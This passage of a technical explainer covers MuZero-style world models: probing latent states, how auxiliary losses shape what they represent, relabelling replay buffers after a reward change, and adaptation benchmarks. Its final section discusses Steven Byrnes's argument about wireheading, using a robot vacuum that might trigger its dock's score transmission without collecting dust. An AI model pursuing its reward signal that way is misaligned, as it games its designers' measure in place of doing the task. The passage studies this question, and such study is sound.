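To find out whether the decoder had changed the agents' play, the researchers trained a second agent without one for each game:

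| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1089 | 1000 | Elo rating |
| Gomoku | 1049 | 1000 | Elo rating |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Average score |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,529 | 3,733 | Average score |
| Pong | 19.65 | 20.07 | Average score |

The researchers conclude that the decoder has no significant overall effect on performance. An 89-point Elo advantage corresponds to winning about 62% of games, but differences between training runs could explain it. In Go, agents with different weights on the decoder's loss had ratings from 919 to 1131, with no clear trend.

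In the Atari games, both agents in each pair also used a *consistency loss*, which pulls predicted latent states toward encoded ones. The table therefore isolates the effect of the decoder but does not compare these agents with the original MuZero.

### Why a jointly trained decoder can mislead

Similar playing strength does not mean that the two agents have similar latent states. With a jointly trained decoder, the total loss is

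$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{decoder}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the decoder's error. Backpropagation sends that error through the decoder into the representation and dynamics functions. Training therefore changes the latent states so that they contain whatever the decoder needs to reproduce the observation.

In the mine where diamonds score nothing, ordinary MuZero can give diamond rooms and gravel rooms the same latent state. A decoder trained to draw the object on the floor would then make errors, and training the model jointly with the decoder would reduce those errors by giving the two kinds of room different latent states. Someone who saw diamonds in the decoded pictures might conclude that ordinary MuZero represents them, even though the joint training caused the model to do so.

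A *frozen probe* avoids this problem. Researchers fit this small readout after training, using the latent states as fixed inputs, so only the probe's own weights change. A *stop gradient* provides the same separation during training by blocking the decoder's error from reaching the agent's networks. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) used a stop gradient to produce pictures from an unmodified MuZero's latent states and compared them with those from a MuZero trained to reconstruct its observations.

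Several experiments show that letting the error through can change the model:

- *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) added a probe's error to the training loss of a game-playing model. The player's height, speed and angle became easier to extract from its internal state.
- Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to a version of MuZero that used search only to make training targets. This version had earned nothing in Acrobot, but with the new loss it began to earn rewards. In most other tasks, final performance hardly changed.
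- *DINO-WM* (2024), a world model built on a pretrained image network, normally uses a separately trained decoder. Sending the decoder's error back into the part that predicts future states made performance worse.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* reports that in Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The consistency loss also made them clearer. A higher weight both trains the decoder more strongly and changes the latent states, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Fitting new probes to frozen copies of each agent would separate them.

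The study's pictures therefore come from MuZero agents trained with a decoder and, in Atari, a consistency loss. They are good evidence of what those agents' search trees contain, but weaker evidence about ordinary MuZero, which may preserve less of the board or screen. Failures are more informative, because if the ball is missing even after training that encouraged the network to keep it, a designer should not assume that ordinary MuZero has kept it.

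### Fitting and interpreting a frozen probe

A probe's score should be compared with a sensible baseline. In the mine, a probe that always predicts "gravel" is right 90% of the time without using the latent state. One that always predicts a 10% chance of a diamond has a mean squared error of 0.09, which equals the variance, so its *R*² is 0. The *R*² score shows that neither probe has found information about the diamond in the latent state.

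Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, compared probes with several controls. The study covered two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, which learn to predict future screens. These are the *R*² scores for simple linear probes in Breakout:

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained IRIS model | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
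| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw screen pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The probe recovers the paddle and score well from the trained model, but it does just as well on raw pixels, so these results are weak evidence of learning. The ball results are better evidence because the same probe fails on both the pixels and the untrained model. The ball's vertical position is still hard to extract, even though IRIS is trained to predict the screen.

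A linear probe can score low even when the information is present. In one layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an *R*² of −0.27, while a small neural network reached 0.91. But a more powerful probe may compute more of the answer itself, which is another reason to run it on an untrained model.

Information can also be present without affecting the model's predictions. Zhang tested whether IRIS uses the information by shifting its internal states in the direction that a probe associated with each object. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, and shifts in the direction for the paddle had about 16 times the effect of shifts in the direction for the ball. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses the information. But a larger shift in almost any direction might change the predictions more, so the test should include shifts of the same size in random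 directions, which Zhang does not report. The evidence would be stronger if changing the ball's encoded position to the left made the model predict what happens when the ball is on the left.

Probes on encoded states also don't test the dynamics function. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this by planning with a perfect simulator and gradually adding noise to its transitions. The agent's reward fell, but the probes remained perfect because the noise did not affect the encoded states. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in trained models on PushT, a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Four models had probe scores between 0.89 and 0.90 for the physical state, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

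A tester therefore also needs to probe the unrolled latent states. Applying the original probe to them shows whether a readout fitted to real observations still works during the search. Fitting a new probe at each depth shows whether the states contain the information at all. If only the new probe succeeds, the dynamics function has kept the information but changed its form, and a designer may be able to fix the readout without retraining the agent.

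### A checklist for testing a model

1. Save frozen copies of the networks, and note every loss used to train them, including any decoder or consistency loss.
2. Plot reward errors at each depth, separately for the agent's usual actions and for unlikely ones.
3. Run the search with the policy prior and with a uniform prior. If a simulator is available, repeat both with the simulator in place of the model.
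4. Compare the agent's play with and without search, including in situations that it did not train on.
5. Fit probes to frozen latent states, and test them on complete episodes that were not used for fitting, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
6. Run the same probes on an untrained network, on raw observations and with shuffled labels.
7. Test the probes on unrolled states to at least the depth that the search reaches, and fit new ones at each depth.
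8. Include enough examples of whatever the designer cares about, especially if it is rare or has no effect on reward.

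## Choosing extra training signals so that the model represents more

If tests show that the latent state lacks information a designer needs, the designer can add another loss to MuZero's training objective. The new loss changes the latent state during training, as the error of a jointly trained decoder does.

Common losses differ a lot in what they require the model to represent. The differences are easy to calculate in the mine where diamonds score nothing. Suppose the agent sees each room as a 96-by-96-pixel image, in which the diamond or gravel covers 3 by 3 pixels. MuZero's own loss allows the model to give every room the same latent state.

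### Matching predicted latent states to encoded ones

A consistency loss trains the model to predict latent states close to the encodings of the observations that actually follow. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) added such a loss to MuZero in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* and called the agent EfficientZero. They argue that MuZero's targets carry too little information to train a model on a small amount of play. A reward is a single number and often zero, value targets are noisy, and policy targets come from a search that depends on the model. A latent state has at least a few hundred numbers, so each observation supplies a much richer target.

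Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, use the same loss in a successor that also handles continuous actions. For the *k*-th unrolled step it is

$$\ell^c_k = -\cos\Big(P_2\big(P_1(s^k)\big),\; \text{sg}\big[P_1(\bar s_{t+k})\big]\Big)$$

where *s^k* is the predicted latent state, *s̄* is the one encoded from the real observation, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are small extra networks, and sg is a stop gradient. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss is lowest when the two projections line up.

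Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 steps in each, or about two hours of play. The scores are percentages of a human tester's:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 88% | 34% |
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |

EfficientZero makes two other changes, but removing either one lowered the scores less. One corrects value targets from old games. The other predicts a running sum of rewards instead of the reward at each step, because it is easier to predict that a Pong player will lose the point, for example, than exactly when. To replace the predicted reward for each step, a designer would have to recover it from the differences between successive sums.

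To test the effect of the consistency loss, Ye and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a decoder to them. The decoder could redraw the current screen whether or not the agent had trained with the loss, but it could redraw the next five screens from predicted latent states only if the agent had. Without the loss, the dynamics function may lose the information or keep it in a form the decoder can't read. The researchers describe a shift between latent states encoded from real screens and predicted ones, which fits the second explanation at least in part. Under either explanation, a readout fitted to real screens is more likely to work during search if the agent has trained with a consistency loss.

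The extra networks limit this benefit. EfficientZero matches the latent states only after *P*₁ has transformed them, so the states themselves can still differ in any way that *P*₁ ignores. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, a planning agent for simulated robots, compare the latent states directly:

$$\ell^c_k = \big\lVert s^k - \text{sg}[\bar s_{t+k}] \big\rVert^2$$

This version is safer for a designer who wants to apply one readout to both kinds of state. TD-MPC2 also trains its policy prior separately, so policy errors don't change the latent state. The latent state therefore has to support predictions of reward, value and the next latent state, but not of the action.

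A consistency loss adds some computation during training, because the learner has to encode the later observations as well as the first, but it adds none when the agent acts.

### Preventing collapse to a constant

A consistency loss has an easy but useless solution called *collapse*, in which the representation function returns the same vector for every observation and the dynamics function returns that vector after every action. Every prediction then matches its target perfectly.

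The stop gradient makes collapse less likely because the learner treats the encoded state as fixed and corrects only the prediction. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by moving the encoded state toward the prediction, and the quickest way to make every target predictable is to make them all alike. EfficientZero also applies *P*₂ to the prediction but not to the target, a design it takes from SimSiam, a method for learning image features without labels. Both measures steer training away from collapse but don't rule it out, because a constant encoded state would still have the lowest possible consistency loss.

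The reward and value losses rule out a complete collapse, because a constant latent state can't predict different rewards for different situations. TD-MPC2 relies on these losses and the stop gradient to prevent collapse. It also divides the latent state into groups of numbers and rescales each group to sum to 1. Hansen and colleagues introduced this rescaling to keep the training signal from growing out of control, and it doesn't rule out collapse by itself, because the groups in a constant vector can also sum to 1.

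None of this prevents a partial collapse. In the mine, a model that merges the rooms satisfies MuZero's loss and has a consistency error of zero. A model that encodes a diamond as 1 and gravel as 0 has a higher error because it can't predict what the next room holds. Its best prediction is 0.1, which gives an average squared error of 0.09. The stop gradient keeps training from removing that error by erasing the diamond from the target, but nothing in the loss rewards the model for encoding the diamond.

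Training for consistency is therefore a good way to preserve information through unrolling once the representation function has encoded it, but it does not ensure that the function will encode a particular object.

*Contrastive* losses instead prevent complete collapse by making the model pick out the real future observation from a set that also includes observations from other moments. If every latent state were the same, the model could only guess. However, it needs to encode only enough to tell the candidates apart, so if the wall colour identifies the right room, the latent state can leave out the diamond.

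### Redrawing the observation

A *reconstruction loss* trains a decoder to reproduce the observation from the latent state. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced DreamerV3, the best-known agent trained this way. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same training settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a planned sequence of easier tasks. Its reward depended on progress toward the diamond, so this success doesn't show that reconstruction alone would have kept information about diamonds in the latent state.

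DreamerV3 does not search when it acts. Its policy network learns from sequences that the model imagines, and then picks actions directly. The model's loss has three parts:

- **Prediction.** The model has to reproduce the observation, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues.
- **Dynamics.** The predicted distribution over latent states has to match the encoded one.
- **Representation.** The encoded distribution has to move toward the predicted one, which makes latent states easier to predict. This part has a tenth of the weight of each of the others.

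The representation part could encourage collapse, because latent states are easiest to predict when they contain no information. The decoder works against this because it can't reconstruct different observations from the same state. Hafner and colleagues also stop training the dynamics and representation parts whenever the mismatch falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so these parts no longer push the encoder to discard detail for a slightly better prediction. A surprising event can still exceed this limit. If a diamond has a 10% chance of appearing and does appear, the mismatch is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and the representation part weakly trains the encoder not to record it.

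*MuDreamer* (2024), which proposes a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, describes the pixel loss as making all information about the observation pass through the latent state. This would require a perfect reconstruction, which training usually doesn't achieve. The remaining errors are often in small objects, because an ordinary reconstruction loss averages over all the pixels and small objects cover few of them.

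In the mine, the object covers 9 of 9,216 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the decoder leaves out a bright object on a dark floor, each of the 9 pixels has a squared error of 1, so the average over the image is 9/9,216, or about 0.001. A brightness error of 3% across the whole image gives about the same average. While the decoder is still learning the walls and lighting, drawing them more accurately reduces the loss much more than drawing the object does.

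The decoder in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* left out the Breakout ball, although the score depends on it. An object that doesn't affect reward is more likely to be left out, because reconstructing its pixels is the only training signal for keeping it in the latent state.

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* reduces this problem by adding the largest error at any single pixel to the average:

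$$\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat x_i)^2 + \max_i\, (x_i - \hat x_i)^2$$

With this loss, leaving out the object gives a loss of about 1.001, while the 3% error everywhere gives about 0.002, so the missing object now counts about 500 times as much. However, the extra term always depends only on the pixel with the largest error, so an unpredictable flickering light could determine its value.

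Reconstruction requires a decoder, which may be as large as the encoder. That study used one with 10 blocks of layers, mirroring its encoder. The designer can discard the decoder after training, but the latent state will still use some of its capacity to represent background details.

The choice of latent states used to train the decoder also matters. DreamerV3 trains its decoder on states that already include information from the current observation, and relies on the dynamics loss to make imagined states similar to them. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* also trains the decoder on unrolled states, so errors in reconstructing future observations directly correct the dynamics function. Training on unrolled states is the more direct approach for a readout that has to work deep in a search tree.

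### Predicting labelled quantities

A designer who already knows what matters can add an output, or *head*, that predicts it. If *y* is the labelled quantity and *ŷ* the prediction, the loss is

$$\ell^y = \sum_{k=0}^{5} m_{t+k}\,\big(y_{t+k} - \hat y^k\big)^2$$

where *m* is 1 if a label exists for that moment and 0 if it doesn't. A simulator can often supply labels from its own memory. On a physical robot, people may have to label recorded images, but they can label just a sample.

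In the mine, let *y* be 1 if the current room has a diamond and 0 otherwise. A model that merges the rooms does best by always predicting 0.1, which gives an average squared error of 0.09. A model that tells them apart has an error of 0. With reconstruction, telling the rooms apart reduces the average loss by only 0.09 × 9/9,216, or about 0.00009. If the two losses have equal weight, predicting *y* therefore gives the model about a thousand times as much incentive to encode the diamond.

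This label helps only in the room the agent can see. For the next room, the best possible prediction is 0.1 whether or not the model distinguishes diamonds from gravel. If the label were instead the number of diamonds collected so far, it would rise by 1 when the agent takes a diamond and stay the same when it takes gravel. To predict that count, the model would have to recognise the object, carry that information into the dynamics function and combine it with the action.

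This would work only if the agent takes objects. If it digs in every room, the count stays at zero and a head that always predicts zero makes no errors. If it takes the object in a random tenth of the rooms, the count rises on only 1% of steps, so a designer would probably need to sample those steps more often during training. The observations also have to contain enough information to predict the count. An agent that receives only the last 32 images can't count a diamond it collected 100 rooms ago unless the screen shows the total.

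There is less evidence for labelled heads than for the other losses. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* found that training on labelled physical quantities made them easier to extract from a model's internal state. Unlabelled quantities also became easier to extract, but the loss doesn't guarantee this, which is the main reason to consider broader losses. A head can also fit its labels well and still fail in situations that the labels don't cover.

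### New levels and new tasks

The study of procedural generalization compared three extra losses in MuZero: contrastive, reconstruction and *self-predictive*. The self-predictive loss is a type of consistency loss whose targets come from an older copy of the networks. The researchers tested the agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. After training for 30 million frames per game, the agents played levels they had not seen. A score of 0 is the benchmark's minimum and 1 its maximum:

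| Training levels | MuZero | With contrastive loss | With self-predictive loss | With reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

All three losses helped, especially when the agents trained on at least 100 levels. With 500 levels, the contrastive version reached MuZero's final score after a third of the training. The ranking of the three losses is less certain, because most of the results for other numbers of levels come from one run each. Even with 500 levels, separate runs with reconstruction scored between 0.54 and 0.75.

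The effects varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. With 500 training levels, the contrastive loss raised the score in Plunder from 0.17 to 0.94 but lowered it in Dodgeball from 0.77 to 0.29. Reconstruction had little effect on either. Designers therefore have reason to compare losses on their own task instead of picking the one with the best average.

A fuller model doesn't always play better. In the game Chaser, reconstruction let the latent state keep the character's position over several imagined steps, while ordinary MuZero kept it precisely only for the current step, yet both scored 0.24 on new levels. The contrastive and self-predictive losses raised the score to 0.89. Reconstruction might still have been worthwhile for someone who needs to read the character's position from the latent state.

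The targets for the contrastive and self-predictive losses also contained no information about motion. The agents normally received the last 15 images, but the researchers made each target by giving the encoder 15 copies of a single image. This improved the contrastive loss's results, but it means that these losses don't directly require the latent state to represent speed.

The results were much weaker when the reward function changed. The researchers trained agents on either 10 or 45 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using 50 million frames, and tested them on new tasks before and after another 10 million frames of training. These are the success rates:

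| Agent | 10 training tasks: before | 10 training tasks: after | 45 training tasks: before | 45 training tasks: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 26.5% | 94.1% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| With contrastive loss | 17.0% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 77.3% |
| With self-predictive loss | 17.8% | 51.3% | 16.0% | 77.2% |
| With reconstruction loss | 25.0% | 97.5% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction made little difference, and the other two losses did considerable harm after training on 10 tasks. According to Oh, a central advantage of world models is that once an agent has learned how its environment works, it can take on a new task by changing the goal or reward function. These results suggest that adding a general-purpose loss to MuZero is not enough to make its world model reusable in this way.

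These results don't show that the models lacked the necessary information, however. Nobody told the agents what the new task was, so they had to infer it from recent rewards and images. The researchers suggest that finding the new reward may have been the main difficulty, and that the training data covered too little outside the original tasks. Supplying the new goal as a formula would avoid only the first problem.

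### How the methods compare on limited data

Wang and colleagues published a broad comparison in 2024. The Atari scores use the same two hours of play per game as before. The control scores are averages over 20 simulated robot tasks, out of 1,000, with 50,000 to 100,000 steps for agents that receive the physical state and 100,000 to 200,000 for those that receive images:

| Agent | Extra signal | Atari mean | Atari median | Control from physical state | Control from images |
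|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | None | 56% | 23% | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction | 112% | 49% | 517 | 499 |
| TD-MPC2 | Consistency | – | – | 741 | – |
| EfficientZero | Consistency | 194% | 109% | – | – |
| EfficientZero V2 | Consistency | 243% | 129% | 723 | 726 |

EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3 in 50 of 66 tasks and came close to TD-MPC2 in control tasks where the input is the physical state. It predicted 32 latent states per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2. In Atari it also scored higher than BBF, a model-free method with a mean score of 225% and a median of 92%. Its lead over other methods narrowed when they all had more data.

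These standings are from 2024 and apply to small data budgets. They compare whole agents, which differ in search, networks and value targets as well as extra losses. EfficientZero's own test with the consistency loss removed is much better evidence of what that loss contributes.

An extra loss can't make up for missing experience either, because every loss here trains the model on what the agent has encountered. In the road-crossing game Freeway, if the agent never reaches the far side of the road, the model has no examples of what happens there. MuZero and EfficientZero both scored 21.8 in this game, while DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 scored 0.

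### The case for a narrower loss

Each extra loss uses some of the network's capacity. Voelcker and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a car's video feed, which could waste capacity on predicting clouds. If the sky fills half of a 96 by 96 image, it has 512 times as many pixels as a 3 by 3 object, and a reconstruction loss weights it in proportion. Hansen and colleagues add that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily improve control. They say that leaving out the decoder helps models of modest size learn from large datasets. They trained a single TD-MPC2 agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks.

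Hafner and colleagues explain that simpler latent states help in complex 3D scenes, which contain a lot of unnecessary detail. But in a game with a fixed background, a few pixels may decide the outcome, and pushing the model toward simpler states could erase them. Combining the 1-nat limit with the low weight on the representation part let them use the same settings in both kinds of environment.

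Voelcker and colleagues tested whether a *value-aware* loss, one that trains the model to support correct value estimates, improves on consistency alone. They used three simulated robots without added noise. On the two easier tasks, with a walking robot and a four-legged one, the value-aware losses brought no decisive gain. On the hardest, with a running humanoid, MuZero's loss and a related one both did clearly better than consistency alone. With smaller networks, MuZero's loss also had a steady advantage on the two easier tasks, but no method beat random play on the humanoid.

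This is good evidence for keeping the value loss when the environment is too complex for the network, but weaker evidence for using it alone, because every agent in the comparison also had a consistency loss. Without a consistency loss, the related value-aware loss failed completely in the larger tasks. The two kinds of loss seem to work best together, with consistency stabilising the model and the value loss directing its limited capacity toward what affects the return.

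A reasonable starting point is therefore MuZero's loss with a direct consistency loss, plus a labelled head for each quantity the designer can name. Reconstruction is worth adding when nobody knows in advance which visible details will matter, or when labels are too expensive. The weights need tuning for each setup. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* gave reconstruction a weight of 25 in Atari, while the Procgen experiments used 1 with a different form of the loss. The designer should then test the unrolled states on the quantity of interest, since every one of these losses leaves something out:

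| Training signal | What the latent state must represent | What it may drop |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero's loss alone | Differences that affect reward, value or the search's choice of action | Everything else, including the diamonds in the mine |
| MuZero's loss with consistency (EfficientZero and EfficientZero V2) | The same differences, in a form that the dynamics function can predict | Anything irrelevant to reward, value and policy; any detail that the projection ignores can also differ between predicted and encoded states |
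| Consistency with reward and value (TD-MPC2) | Differences that affect reward or value, in the same form in predicted and encoded states | Anything irrelevant to reward and value |
| MuZero's loss with a contrastive loss | Enough detail to pick out the real future observation from the other candidates | Details that the candidates share, or that the model doesn't need to tell them apart |
| Reconstruction with reward and dynamics (DreamerV3) | Most of what is visible, weighted by its effect on pixel error | Small or faint objects, and anything the observations don't reveal |
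| MuZero's loss with labelled heads | Each named quantity, where labels exist and the observations contain the answer | Any quantity without a label that doesn't affect reward, value or policy |

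## Changing the reward of a trained agent, and what the agent pursues meanwhile

Even if extra training signals make the latent state represent diamonds, a MuZero agent in the mine will keep digging for coal as long as only coal earns a reward. Changing the reward function changes the agent's plans only after further training.

### What still reflects the old reward

Suppose the designer starts paying 5 for taking a diamond and leaves the other rewards alone. The best policy is now to take the diamonds and dig everywhere else. It earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 per room, so with a discount of 0.9 the average room is worth 14 instead of 10. In a diamond room, the trained networks are wrong in three ways:

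| Prediction | What the agent has learned | Correct under the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking the diamond | 0 | 5 |
| Value of the room | 10 | 17.6 |
| Policy prior for taking the diamond | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |

The value of a gravel room also has to rise, from 10 to 13.6, because a gravel room can lead to rooms with diamonds.

The predicted reward can change first, since its target comes straight from the environment. Once the model predicts a reward of 5 for taking the diamond, a search that tries this action estimates a return of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, compared with 10 for digging, so it makes the right choice even though it has added a new reward to an old value. But the search has to try the action first, and if the prior for taking is 0.001, the exploration bonus after 50 simulations is only about 0.009, on a scale where the best estimate is 1. MuZero's exploration noise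 helps only at the root of the search tree, so the search will overlook diamonds a few rooms ahead until the prior has changed.

A model that gives every room the same latent state can make only one prediction for taking an object. If the agent takes objects at random, that prediction is at best 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which gives a return of 9.5. Digging still looks better, so the agent keeps digging in every room until the representation function learns to tell diamonds from gravel.

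The amount of retraining depends more on how much the change in reward alters the best policy than on the size of the change. Doubling every reward would make all the predicted rewards and values wrong, but the old policy prior would still be right, and a search using the old estimates would still choose the right actions.

### Relabelling stored games

The designer doesn't always have to wait for new play. *Relabelling* means recomputing the reward signals in the replay buffer with the new reward function. This works if the new reward depends only on things that the buffer contains:

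$$u'_{t+1} = f(o_1,\dots,o_{t+1},\,a_{t+1})$$

Here *u*′ is the new reward, *o* stands for the stored observations, and *a* is the action that led to the last of them. In the mine, the stored image shows the object and the buffer records the agent's actions, so a short program can find every step on which the agent took a diamond and set the reward there to 5. But if the robot vacuum's owner starts rewarding quietness and the robot has stored only camera images, nobody can work out how loud it was, so it has to clean for some more evenings with a microphone.

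The buffer must also contain the relevant actions. An agent that always dug has no stored steps to which the reward of 5 applies, and one that took the object in a random tenth of the rooms has only about 100 such steps in every 10,000. Once the agent starts to act differently, it needs new games in any case, because its new policy will reach situations that the old games don't cover, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's model is least accurate in those situations.

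The buffer also holds search results, which relabelling alone does not fix:

| Stored item | After the reward changes |
|---|---|
| Observations and actions | Still valid |
| Reward signals | Recompute them, or discard the steps where this is impossible |
| Visit counts | Replace them with new searches |
| Search values | Replace them with new searches, or with a current value estimate |

Reanalyse can supply the new search results, but if the designer runs it without relabelling the stored rewards, every old game continues to train the networks on the old reward. Even with relabelling, a search run before the reward predictions have improved will mostly reproduce the old choices.

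Corrected rewards then take time to affect the values of distant positions. With a value target that sums five rewards, a corrected reward directly affects only the positions up to five steps before it. The values of earlier positions improve only after the values nearer the reward have improved. A correction takes about 20 such stages to reach a position 100 steps before the reward, or somewhat fewer if the searches look well ahead.

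### Tests with a local change of reward

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, measured how well an agent spreads the news of a changed reward through its policy. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where researchers use similar tests to tell planning from habit. LoCA stands for local change adaptation.

The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. At first the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2. Once the agent has mastered this task, the researchers lower the reward at T1 to 1 and train the agent only in a small area around T1, which it cannot leave. Finally, they let it train in the whole environment. Only one reward has changed, but the best policy now leads to T2 instead of T1 from almost everywhere. An ideal planner would not need the last phase, because it would already have learned the route to T2 and the reward there.

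Outdated values can send an agent to the wrong end point even if it predicts the new reward perfectly. From a position ten steps from each end point, with a discount of 0.97, going to T1 used to be worth 4 × 0.97⁹ = 3.04 and is now worth 0.76, while going to T2 is worth 1.52. A search that looks five steps ahead reaches neither end point, so it relies on the values of the positions where it stops. If the agent still assigns the old value of 3.54 to the position halfway to T1, the search estimates that going to T1 is worth 0.97⁵ × 3.54 = 3.04, and the agent heads there as before.

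The score in this test is the *regret*:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

where *f* is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that always fails for the first 1,000 steps of the last phase and always succeeds afterwards has a regret of 1,000.

Van Seijen and colleagues used a version of Mountain Car in which T1 is the top of the hill and T2 is the bottom, where the car has to come almost to rest:

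| Agent | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | Regret after the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ), a model-free method | 12,550 | 7,300 |
| MuZero, best setting | 15,210 | 2,240 |
| Ideal planner | – | 0 |

MuZero adapted much faster than the model-free agent but was still far from ideal, on a task much simpler than most Atari games. Doubling the search to 100 simulations made little difference. Unrolling the model for five steps instead of three during training helped MuZero learn from scratch but did not help it adapt. The exploration noise at the root mattered more. Regret was 5,930 with a noise weight of 0.1, 2,240 with 0.2 and 4,350 with 0.4. At 0.6 and above, MuZero no longer found the right policy. These figures come from an independent implementation of MuZero.

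Van Seijen and colleagues were not sure of the cause, but they found a possible one in a small grid experiment. They compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead from a single action. The two-step and five-step models don't take the later actions as input, so their predictions depend on the agent continuing to behave as it did in training. After the first two phases, the one-step model had a regret of 1,680, compared with 24,870 for the two-step model and 34,770 for the five-step model, which did no better than it would have done from scratch.

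MuZero's dynamics function takes every action as an input, so it doesn't have quite this fault, but its values do assume a policy. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, think MuZero's outdated value targets far from T1 are partly to blame.

Wan and colleagues also made the test stricter by calling an agent adaptive only if it reaches nearly the best possible return everywhere while still training only around T1. In a grid world, three planning agents learned the original task equally well, but only the one that updated the values of randomly chosen states passed. Of the other two, one updated only the value of its current state and one used a two-step model. Both earned less than a model-free agent that had hardly changed its policy. The model-free agent kept heading for T1 and collected the reduced reward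 of 1, while the two failing planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. An agent with partly updated estimates can therefore do worse for a while than one that still pursues the old goal.

The researchers then tested two agents that learn from images, PlaNet and DreamerV2 (a predecessor of DreamerV3), on a simulated arm that has to reach one of two targets. Neither adapted, whether the researchers kept or cleared the old episodes in the replay buffer. When they kept the episodes, DreamerV2 kept predicting too high a reward at T1, and it still went to the inferior target even after much longer training everywhere. When they cleared the buffer, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1 but lost its reward predictions for everywhere else. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network trained only on new data loses what it learned from the old.

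Later work avoided this dilemma. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) removes old samples only from the part of the environment where new ones are arriving. With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted and came close to the best possible performance. DreamerV2's predicted reward at T1 fell to about 1, the correct value. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) instead divides the environment among several models, so that retraining one does not change the others, and applies this to PlaNet and Dreamer.

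The agents in these tests had to discover the reward change themselves. A designer who changes the reward deliberately could relabel the stored visits to T1, which would remove the outdated rewards while keeping the rest of the data. That should prevent both the interference and the forgetting. But MuZero would still need new value targets for states far from T1, and neither van Seijen and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues report a test of MuZero with relabelled games and recomputed targets.

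### Does a planning agent aim at the reward signal?

If the reward changes after training, MuZero keeps choosing actions with estimates of the old reward until retraining is complete. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the gap between what an agent pursues and the reward it receives is permanent. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he argues that such an agent does pursue something when it plans, but generally not the maximum of the reward signal. It plans with learned estimates, which a separate training process adjusts only after the reward arrives.

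What the agent pursues therefore depends on which features of the world the training process credits with the reward. Byrnes calls one of his main points "Finders Keepers": the first thing that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit. A simple predictor shows why. Suppose the robot vacuum estimates its reward as

$$\hat r = w_d\, d + w_s\, s$$

where *d* is 1 if it picks up the dust in a room, *s* is 1 if the dock is about to transmit a score, and training changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error *u* − *r̂*. If the robot learns about dust first, *w_d* rises to 10 and the error falls to zero. When the robot later discovers that the dock's transmission predicts the reward equally well, there is no error left to raise *w_s*. A plan to trigger the transmission without collecting any dust has a predicted reward of 0, so the robot has no reason to choose it. If the robot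 had learned about both at the same time, each weight would have risen to 5, and the same plan would have looked half as good as cleaning.

Byrnes gives two more reasons why the reward signal itself may get little credit. Credit may go mainly to events just before the unexpected reward, and the signal arrives too late to be one of them. Learning may also favour simple features of what the agent senses over abstract ideas such as "my reward".

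These are tendencies, and Byrnes says it is complicated whether an agent will come to pursue its reward signal. In the linear example, MuZero's penalty on large weights would work against Finders Keepers. The penalty is proportional to 10² + 0² = 100 if dust has all the credit, but to 5² + 5² = 50 if dust and the transmission share it equally, so long training would slowly move some of the credit to the transmission.

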